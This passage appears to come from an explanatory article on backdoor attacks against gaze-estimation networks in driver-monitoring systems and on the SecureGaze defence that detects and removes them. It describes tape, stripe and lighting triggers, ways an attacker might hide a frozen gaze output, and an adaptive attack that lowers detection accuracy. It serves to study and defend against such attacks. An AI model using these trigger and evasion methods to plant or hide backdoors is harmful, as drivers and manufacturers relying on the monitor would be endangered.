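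The test conditions also differed from those in a car in ways that affect the result. The test used an ordinary webcam instead of a near-infrared camera, and people looked only 10 to 19 degrees away from the target on average, whereas a driver looking at his lap is well over 30 degrees from the road. Larger shifts in the gaze estimate seem possible. In a digital test on a dataset with much more varied gaze and head poses, a backdoor caused an average error of 44.5 degrees. White tape is a coarse enough trigger that a near-infrared camera would probably still capture it, and the attacker could train the backdoor for such a camera.

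In a car, a constant output might reveal the attack. The taped subjects looked at four corners, but the model's output stayed at almost the same direction. Drivers normally check mirrors and instruments, so software could flag a gaze that does not move for a minute. An attacker could try to avoid detection by showing the trigger only when he wants to look away, or by using a model that adds natural-looking movement, but Du and colleagues did not test either method.

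Some digital triggers would be harder to use in a car. In the bachelor's thesis *Full Image Backdoor Attacks on Gaze Estimation Networks*, Surdykowski (2025) spread the trigger over the entire image. Fine stripes that changed each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 moved every test estimate to within five degrees of the target. Camera noise would obscure stripes that faint, and no one could project them precisely onto a moving face. A second trigger, which looked like a slight, uneven change in lighting, succeeded in 24% of images at a strength of 5 levels and 93% at 20. The target was again straight ahead, so some successes at the lowest strength may come from people who were already looking roughly that way. Sunlight through a side window could hide such a trigger or set it off by accident, and Surdykowski left real lighting for later work.

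### Finding the trigger and removing it

The defender in *SecureGaze* has the finished model and a small set of clean photographs with correct gaze labels, but knows neither the trigger nor the target. Defences for classifiers often try every possible label as the target, which is impossible when the output is a continuous direction. Many also look for a few tampered neurons, because a few strong neurons can decide which label gets the highest score. A gaze estimator instead adds up the contributions of all its neurons.

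Du and colleagues instead look for a small change that makes every face give the same gaze. They train a second network to turn each clean photograph x into an altered one x′ by solving

minimise λ₁ · variance of G(x′) + λ₂ · R + average |x′ − x|

where G is the gaze estimator and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term rewards altered photographs that all produce similar directions, and the last keeps the alterations small. R concerns the step just before the output, where the estimator compares a list of internal values with its final weights. It divides the spread of the angles between the two for altered photographs by the spread for clean ones. In four gaze models with backdoors, this ratio was between 0.03 and 0.05 when the trigger was present. An earlier paper by the same group, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, found ratios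 below 0.1 in head-pose models as well.

At first the search obscured the eyes, which makes all the gaze estimates alike even without a backdoor. The team therefore limited how much the search could change the areas where the estimator was most sensitive. If a very small alteration still makes the outputs agree, the defence classifies the model as backdoored. It then briefly retrains the model on the altered photographs with their correct labels, so that the trigger stops working. The search took about 12 minutes on a desktop computer and the retraining under two minutes, both before the model goes into use.

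In tests with five digital attacks and the two main photograph collections, gaze estimates for triggered images were off from the true direction by 10 to 20 degrees before the repair and by 2.5 to 4.1 degrees after it. The method also repaired two head-pose models, which matters for cars because a driver monitor may rely on head pose when the eyes are not visible.

In the tape test, the last column of the table is consistent with a successful repair but cannot prove it, because an estimate can be 16 degrees from the attacker's target and still point the wrong way. The plotted estimates are better evidence because they form four groups that match the corners of the monitor and overlap with the estimates made without tape. For all four people, however, the repaired model's estimates with tape were 0.9 to 2.3 degrees closer to the attacker's target than the original model's estimates without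 tape. That could be a trace of the backdoor or a difference between recordings.

The detection method found 199 of 200 backdoored models on the two main collections but also flagged 5 of the 40 clean ones. The reported accuracies of 92.5% and 94.5% count each set of clean models five times, once for every attack. If 10 of 1,000 supplied models had backdoors and the same detection and false-alarm rates held, a manufacturer who checked them all would catch all or nearly all 10 but also flag about 124 clean models. These false alarms may be acceptable, since the repair is quick and a flagged model can be retrained from trusted data.

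An attacker who knows the defence can try to keep R close to 1. In the stronger of two such attempts, detection accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.5%, but the gaze estimates landed 10.8 degrees from the attacker's target instead of 1.5. Du and colleagues consider the attack ineffective at that distance. That conclusion is less clear for a driver, who does not need the estimate to hit an exact point on the windscreen, because the triggered estimates were still wrong by 12.8 degrees on average.

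The team acknowledges that the defence is also weak against large triggers, because it flags a model only if the alteration it finds is below a fixed size. Tape and small squares are below that size, but glasses and face masks, which Du and colleagues suggest a driver might use, cover much more of the face. For the tape, they report the repair but not whether the detection step had flagged the model. A test with a mask as the trigger, recorded by a near-infrared camera in a car, would show whether the defence also works for objects a driver could wear without attracting attention.
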